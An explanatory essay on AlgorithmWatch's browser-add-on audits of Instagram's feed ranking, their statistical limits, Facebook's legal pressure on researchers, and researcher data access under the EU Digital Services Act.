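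She and Kayser-Bril both thought that Instagram probably favours nudity in general and that personalisation weakens the effect for some users. To test this, they could have checked whether each volunteer saw a larger share of Anna's swimwear posts than of her other posts, then averaged the results over all pairs of volunteers and creators. Schacht considered a measure that accounted for how many volunteers followed each creator, but found it harder to interpret, partly because the average post reached only 10–15% of the volunteers who could have seen it.

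### Facebook's objection and the patent

Facebook, which owned Instagram, did not answer the team's questions but sent a statement saying the research was "flawed in a number of ways" and that Instagram ranked posts by users' interests, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". AlgorithmWatch said the company never listed the flaws.

The statement is less of a denial than it seems. If people tend to like pictures of bare skin, a program that predicts likes will rank those pictures higher even without a rule about swimwear. Kayser-Bril raised the possibility that audiences preferred them. The reason for the ranking matters for the headline's claim that Instagram "strong-arms users into showing skin", because reflecting followers' tastes is different from promoting bare skin regardless of what they like. It may matter little to the food entrepreneur in his article, who felt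 that her pictures reached few of her 53,000 followers unless she posed in swimwear.

Kayser-Bril's best supporting evidence is a patent that Facebook engineers published in 2015. It describes software that analyses a picture when a user uploads it and calculates an "engagement metric", which helps to decide whether the picture appears in a feed. The calculation can use the past behaviour of all users, as well as that of the person looking at the feed. The patent lists gender, ethnicity and "state of undress" among the features the software could use. This shows that Facebook's engineers had thought of ranking pictures partly by how much skin they showed, and it makes the word "arbitrary" hard to defend. But Instagram may not have used the method in 2020, because companies patent many ideas they never use.

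The team labelled the pictures with Google Vision, whose racial bias Kayser-Bril had reported a few months earlier. He noted that it returned the label "beauty" only for women. Random labelling mistakes would not explain the result, because they would make revealing and other pictures look more alike in the data and push the ratio towards 1. A systematic mistake could distort it, however. For example, if the software tended to label close-ups of people "Bikini" whatever they were wearing, a preference for close-ups would look like a preference for bikinis.

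### Does an outsider need inside data?

Kayser-Bril wrote that the results "fall short of a comprehensive audit" and describe only what happened in the volunteers' feeds. He added that it would "always be impossible to draw definitive conclusions" without Facebook's internal data and access to the servers that run Instagram.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, is much more confident about testing from outside. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she responds to an academic paper that called black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits. She argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating Black patients badly, and that finding out where it goes wrong is a job for the engineers who repair it. She considers explanations of how an algorithm "thinks" almost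 always nonsense, and says even the people who write the code don't really understand it.

O'Neil's argument answers part of Kayser-Bril's worry. He did not need to read Instagram's code to show that creators lose their audience when they show less skin. But O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get, which companies hand over voluntarily or because a regulator insists. This gives her a full record of what a system did to people, though not an explanation of how it works. Kayser-Bril also lacked an explanation, and his data came from only 26 browsers.

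Kayser-Bril needed a log of which followers saw each post and which did not. With it, he could have compared each creator's revealing posts with the same creator's other posts, across all their followers, without reading any code. He was therefore right that he needed internal data, but he could have audited harm without access to Instagram's servers. A log of views would not have shown whether Instagram responded to the skin itself or to the likes it attracted. To learn that, he would have needed something like an experiment in which creators posted matched pictures in random order.

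### Dutch and German politicians

The next study with the add-on was about politics. Before the Dutch election of March 2021, each volunteer followed three members of the Dutch parliament. The broadcaster NOS, the investigative programme Pointer and the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer helped recruit the volunteers. Kayser-Bril wanted to know whether Instagram rewarded extreme content or long captions, and whether politicians shared photos from their private lives to keep their followers loyal.

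AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram "probably prioritizes images of faces and pushes down images that contain text". According to IMPAKT's *Selfies in the upcoming elections*, De Groene concluded that Instagram punishes text and rewards selfies. The politicians chose what to post, so the study was not a controlled experiment, although SIDN Fund, one of the project's funders, calls it one on its page *TAMI*. A selfie may also differ from a policy graphic in its caption, its timing and the number of friends who like it. Facebook again said it had found problems with the method without naming them.

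The Dutch result also suggests another explanation for the swimwear study's finding. Instagram may favour pictures of people over pictures of food or landscapes, which made up many of the other posts. Swimwear pictures would then appear more often than their share of posts, even if pictures of clothed people were favoured just as much. Schacht compared revealing posts with all posts, so her ratio cannot separate a preference for people from a preference for revealing pictures. Comparing only pictures of people could have separated them.

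The German study began on 13 April 2021, when hundreds of volunteers started sharing what they saw from politicians and parties. It ended on 13 July because Facebook had pressed AlgorithmWatch to stop. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung analysed the anonymised data and found that, on average, posts by politicians of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) appeared much higher in volunteers' feeds than those of other parties. In a separate analysis that allowed for how recent and popular each post was, some topics, such as crime and rents, did better than others.

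AlgorithmWatch had used the same technical set-up in the Netherlands and found no advantage for the far right. It explains that it had monitored far fewer far-right politicians there, and that a couple of very large, active accounts dominated the group and skewed the data. This is the Anna and Ben problem in a real dataset. Süddeutsche monitored the same number of accounts for each party, which is a better design, although a few busy accounts can still dominate a party's average.

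AlgorithmWatch stressed that the German findings "do not prove that Instagram favors the far-right, far from it". The AfD might have posted more faces and less text, or the volunteers might have been more interested in the far right, though AlgorithmWatch thought the second explanation very unlikely. It later dropped this caveat in *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*, writing that the project had shown that Instagram "gave preference to right-wing content", though nothing in the published results justified the change.

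The same kind of comparison has since produced much larger gaps on X. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of politicians' posts but 37.9% of those in the "For You" feed, a ratio of about 2.5. For the left-wing populist party BSW, the shares were 1.4% and 10.6%, a ratio of more than 7. A few unusual feeds are less likely to explain gaps this large, but the ratios cannot show whether X promoted the posts because of their party or their style.

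Later projects addressed some of the weaknesses of relying on volunteers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed* used programs to run simulated profiles on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, varying their politics, gender and interests. The researchers could set how active each profile was, so no heavy user could dominate the data, but simulated users have no real history. A Dutch study from 2025, the *Instagram political preferences data donation dataset*, recruited people from an existing survey panel and used records that the participants had requested from Instagram. These records list the creators whose content a person interacted with, so they omit content that Instagram showed the person but that got no reaction.

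Data donation works best for finding out what people see. The Stuttgarter Zeitung reported that German newsrooms and universities had collected data from 681 TikTok users and found that men saw political videos twice as often as women on average. The men also followed more party accounts, so the newspaper had good reason not to attribute the gap to TikTok alone.

### The French report on TikTok

Kayser-Bril returned to the difference between correlation and cause in October 2025, this time as a critic. A committee of French members of parliament had published a report on TikTok's effects on minors' mental health, after interviewing more than 150 people and collecting over 33,000 responses to an online survey. The committee's rapporteur, Laure Miller, said that TikTok use caused attention problems, disrupted sleep and lower self-esteem in teenagers, according to Euronews (2025). TikTok called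 the findings misleading and said the report made it a scapegoat.

Kayser-Bril (2025), in *For politicians, TikTok's algorithm is a handy bogeyman*, objected that politicians wrote that TikTok "provokes" and "amplifies" mental disorders, when academics had described only a correlation between heavy use and anxiety or depression. Anxious teenagers may spend more time on TikTok because they are anxious, and 33,000 survey responses collected at one moment cannot show which came first. He also mocked the report for treating "the" TikTok algorithm as a Holy Grail to be deciphered. He agreed with the politicians that authorities barely apply European platform law and liked their idea of an open standard that would let others design feeds, such as a TikTok feed curated by the broadcaster ARTE.

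His criticism of the causal claims is sound, but he goes too far when he writes that the authors never seriously back up their accusations against TikTok. He says himself that they had published all their testimony and survey data. Other evidence includes Amnesty International's *Dragged into the rabbit hole*, which combines testimony from young people and parents in France with technical research on the platform.

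Kayser-Bril's own 2020 Instagram headline also claimed too much by the standard he applied to the politicians. "Strong-arms" is a causal verb, but the data showed a correlation in the feeds of 26 people. The article itself was more careful than the French report, because it stated its main limits and came with a methods paper that let readers find others.

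## What legal risks do outside researchers run, and does mandated data access remove them?

AlgorithmWatch launched its Instagram add-on on 3 March 2020, and about 1,500 volunteers installed it. In early May 2021, during the German study, Facebook asked for a meeting. According to an unsigned statement by AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said that the project broke its terms of service and that the company would have to "mov[e] to more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not "resolve" the issue. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data it had collected, although its media partners kept anonymised versions. It made the dispute public in August, shortly after Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University.

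### Facebook's two claims

Facebook's terms forbade users to access or collect data "using automated means". AlgorithmWatch replied that its volunteers had only accessed their own feeds and shared them for research. This is a good answer to an accusation of spying, but the clause makes no exception for a user's own feed. The add-on opened Instagram by itself at regular intervals, so it probably did break the terms. No court considered whether to enforce them against people who wanted to share what they saw. AlgorithmWatch also pointed out that Facebook could change its terms with 30 days' notice, and so could forbid a research method it had previously allowed.

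The second claim concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published source code. But the GDPR counts collection as processing, so it applies even to data that a server holds for a moment. That alone would not have made the project illegal, because consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing, and the regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism. Immediate deletion would have helped AlgorithmWatch argue that it had intruded as little as possible.

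Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* quotes a statement in which Facebook said, "We did not threaten to sue them." Facebook also said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the group could comply with the terms and continue its research. AlgorithmWatch called the remark about formal engagement "a thinly veiled threat". Facebook's denial may be literally true, since the quoted remark doesn't mention a lawsuit, but anyone who hears it in a contract dispute has good reason to expect lawyers to get involved.

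AlgorithmWatch's founder, Matthias Spielkamp, spoke of a cease-and-desist request in a 2025 talk, according to the summary in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025). The 2021 statement describes a meeting but no such request. The statement is the safer source because AlgorithmWatch published it within weeks of ending the project.

### Why a small group stops

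AlgorithmWatch believed that its work was ethical and legal, Gizmodo reported at the time, but it stopped because an organisation of its size "cannot risk going to court against a company valued at one trillion dollars". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group with a budget of one million euros a year has an 80% chance of winning, and that losing would cost it 500,000 euros. Its expected loss is only 100,000 euros, but it has a one-in-five chance of losing half a year's budget. Even a victory could occupy its staff for years. The decision to stop is therefore very weak evidence of who was right. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* likewise says that research with data from public web pages can be entirely legal and still not happen because a threatened lawsuit costs too much.

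Gizmodo attributed two sentences of AlgorithmWatch's statement to Kayser-Bril by name, in which he said that digital platforms increasingly shape public debate and that watchdogs, researchers and journalists must be able to hold them to account. The legal arguments are the organisation's. Under his own byline, Kayser-Bril reported in *Facebook goes after the creator of InstaPy* that a lawyer for Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter on 9 November 2021 to Tim Grossmann, a German programmer. As a student, Grossmann had written InstaPy, a free program that automatically likes and comments on Instagram posts. Facebook disabled his Instagram accounts and those of his travel start-up, and he agreed to withdraw the Instagram part of an online course that had earned him about 8,200 euros over several years.

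Facebook had a better case here than against the add-on, because automated likes mislead other users about what is popular, while the add-on only read posts. Kayser-Bril objected that a quick search turned up hundreds of offers of code for harassment and spam on Instagram, and that Facebook did not say what it had done about them. His complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it would not have given Grossmann much of a defence.

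In both this case and the New York one, Facebook did not need to go to court. New York University's Ad Observatory used a browser add-on to collect the political ads that volunteers saw. According to The Markup, Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from its official research tools, but left the add-on alone. Laura Edelson, who led the project, said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had also lost access to data (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook sparks row by cutting off researchers*, 2021). Facebook cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency called this claim "inaccurate" and said that it supported the project. Google had likewise suspended Kayser-Bril's advertiser account.

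### The position in French law

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) give the fullest legal analysis of such tests in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, using France as their example. They distinguish two kinds of audit. A "Bobby" audit checks a precise rule, as a constable checks parked cars. For example, a single flight listed above a cheaper one disproves a travel site's claim to sort flights by price. A "Sherlock" audit sends a system many made-up inputs and uses the answers to build a model of how it behaves.

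The simpler Bobby audit carries more legal risk because it often needs real people's photographs, CVs or profiles. A Sherlock audit can use invented data, but a judge may doubt conclusions that rest on the auditor's own model. Kayser-Bril's LinkedIn test largely avoided both problems because it checked a fixed rule with one test candidate. The Instagram add-on had both problems because it handled real people's data and its conclusions were statistical inferences from a small sample.

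Le Merrer and colleagues argue that an auditor without permission from the law or the company risks prosecution, whatever the audit finds. Under French law, collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means carries up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. A civil court can also refuse illegally obtained evidence unless the judge finds the infringement necessary and proportionate. An auditor who could have used a less intrusive method will struggle to meet that test.

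The EU's whistleblower directive does not help outside researchers, because it covers people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, such as a company's employees. The paper says that journalists have specific protection that researchers lack, but not whether this would defeat a claim over terms of service. It also notes that courts had not yet decided how much weight to give a statistical audit. The Dutch equality body's later ruling on Meta's job ads is encouraging here, though that body is not a court.

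### The case for compulsory access

If platforms had to hand over data, researchers would have less need to take these risks. Companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The data platforms provide can also be wrong. In December 2019, days before the British general election, almost half of the British ads in Facebook's public Ad Library disappeared.

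Kayser-Bril had made a related argument in *Under the Twitter streetlight* in August 2020. He counted academic articles with the names of social networks in their titles and found close to 2,300 for Twitter and 53 for Snapchat, which had twice as many daily users. Twitter therefore had about 87 times as many articles per daily user. He attributed this to a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study whatever is easiest to see, since Twitter shared more data than any other platform.

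Generous access is only one possible reason for this enormous gap. Twitter is older, and most of its posts are public, while Snapchat is largely a private messaging service. Kayser-Bril also quotes the media scholar Tiziano Bonini, who suggested that the press is more eager to cite research on Twitter and Facebook. Twitter's decision to end free access offers a better test than Kayser-Bril's count. If access was the main reason, Twitter's share of new articles should have fallen after 2023.

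The main objection to compulsory access is privacy. Platforms told EU officials that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, answered that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a double standard, but researchers can still misuse data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used an app to collect data on millions of Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy.

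AlgorithmWatch proposed in 2020 that the EU set up intermediary institutions to manage data access. Such an institution could, for example, run a researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals, so nobody outside it would see an individual's records. This would also partly address the companies' worry about trade secrets and security, but even totals could help a competitor or a spammer work out how a feed ranks posts.

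AlgorithmWatch wants compulsory access but says researchers cannot rely on Facebook's data, because the company "cannot be trusted". These positions are consistent if researchers keep collecting some data themselves. If a platform left some posts out of a log, a researcher with only that log could not notice the gap, but the feeds of a few hundred volunteers would reveal it.

### What Article 40 provides

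The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. Article 40 obliges these services to give data, through two routes, to researchers who study "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental well-being.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
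|---|---|---|
| In force | since 2023 | fully since October 2025 |
| Who receives the request | the platform | a national regulator |
| Affiliation | none needed | a research organisation |
| Instagram example | public posts and their captions | a log of which users saw each post |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what their project needs. Those who want internal data must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator of the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve them as "vetted researchers". If it does, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if releasing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential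 information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

Journalists are not excluded from access to public data, although AlgorithmWatch feared in 2022 that they would be. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, said in its decision on X that a platform may not reject someone merely for lacking an affiliation. AlgorithmWatch now addresses its guide for applicants partly to journalists. Kayser-Bril, who works for a non-profit, should find it easier to show independence from commercial interests than a reporter at a newspaper that sells advertising. But applicants may use the data "solely" for research into systemic risks. Marsh and Seiling say it is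 still unclear how far this restricts what researchers produce from the data, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in a news story.

A reporter acting alone cannot use the route to internal data and would need a partner at a university or similar institution. This seriously limits work like the Instagram study, because the log of views that Kayser-Bril lacked is internal.

The law also leaves out many of the systems he has investigated. LinkedIn is on the Commission's list, and the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But Article 40 does not help with Google's image-labelling service for businesses or the software behind police cameras, because they are not online platforms of this kind.

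### Access in practice

The rules for internal data took effect only after the Commission adopted a delegated act (detailed implementing rules) in 2025. Regulators had approved no requests by 16 September 2026, according to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk. Applicants need a data management plan, a privacy assessment and security that meets international standards, and must file a separate application for each platform. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe lessons from their rejected request. Regulators have reason to be careful with internal data, but after almost a year this route had not given researchers any.

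Access to public data has existed for longer and has produced more disputes. The platform decides on each application, and X rejected nearly all of them. Marsh and Seiling, citing the Commission's decision, report that X had no defined process and granted no applications for five months after the duty began. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees assessed the requests part-time. Successful applicants received the equivalent of a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

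In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, including 40 million for failures in researchers' access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported. The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The deadline is therefore January 2027, and it is too early to say whether X's acceptance rate will rise.

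Meta and TikTok have faced less pressure. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. On 30 November 2026 it made promises by Meta legally binding, but they concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The announcement, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers. Verfassungsblog (2024) reported that TikTok's contract for academics required notice of forthcoming research and a review before publication, conditions that would trouble journalists.

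AlgorithmWatch was among the first organisations to request data under the DSA, in February 2024. X refused to provide data for the group's investigation of services that create fake nude pictures of people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!*, from October 2025, also reports that a tool Meta had built for the European elections was "riddled with issues" and that TikTok's data service had accuracy problems. That month AlgorithmWatch joined the Mozilla Foundation and other organisations in a "mass request" for daily lists of the most viral posts in each EU country. Such lists would show which posts spread most widely, but not why a platform had promoted them.

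### Does the law protect scraping and data donation?

Scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, now has some protection. The Commission told X that a contract forbidding qualified researchers to collect public data independently is "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12), and that X must change its terms. Marsh and Seiling conclude that these researchers don't have to ask for permission first. But a platform can still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they qualify. The decision is addressed only to X. Other companies can expect the Commission to take the same view of their terms, but a court could disagree.

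Other legal risks remain. The GDPR applies to scraped data even when the posts are public, and the DSA does not stop a company from suing. X has disputed researchers' rights to data in Germany and sued researchers in Ireland over their reporting, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Peers notes that it is also unclear whether researchers can enforce the DSA in court or must wait for the Commission to act. For a small organisation, that wait may be longer than its planned project.

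Data donation is in a weaker legal position than scraping, because Article 40 does not mention it. The Commission's reasoning covers publicly accessible data, and a personalised feed is visible only to its owner. AlgorithmWatch's study depended on which posts appeared in volunteers' feeds and in what order, which was not public, although AlgorithmWatch could argue that most of the posts themselves were. If Meta objected to the same add-on today, AlgorithmWatch would have a better argument than in 2021 but could still lose.

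Volunteers have a firmer right to their own records. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then pass to a researcher. Ana Pop Stefanija, a doctoral candidate in Brussels whom Kayser-Bril interviewed in 2020, partly used this method. No software has to visit the platform, so a ban on automated collection does not apply. But the company prepares the file and may leave out posts that drew no reaction, as Instagram did in the Dutch data donation study of 2025.
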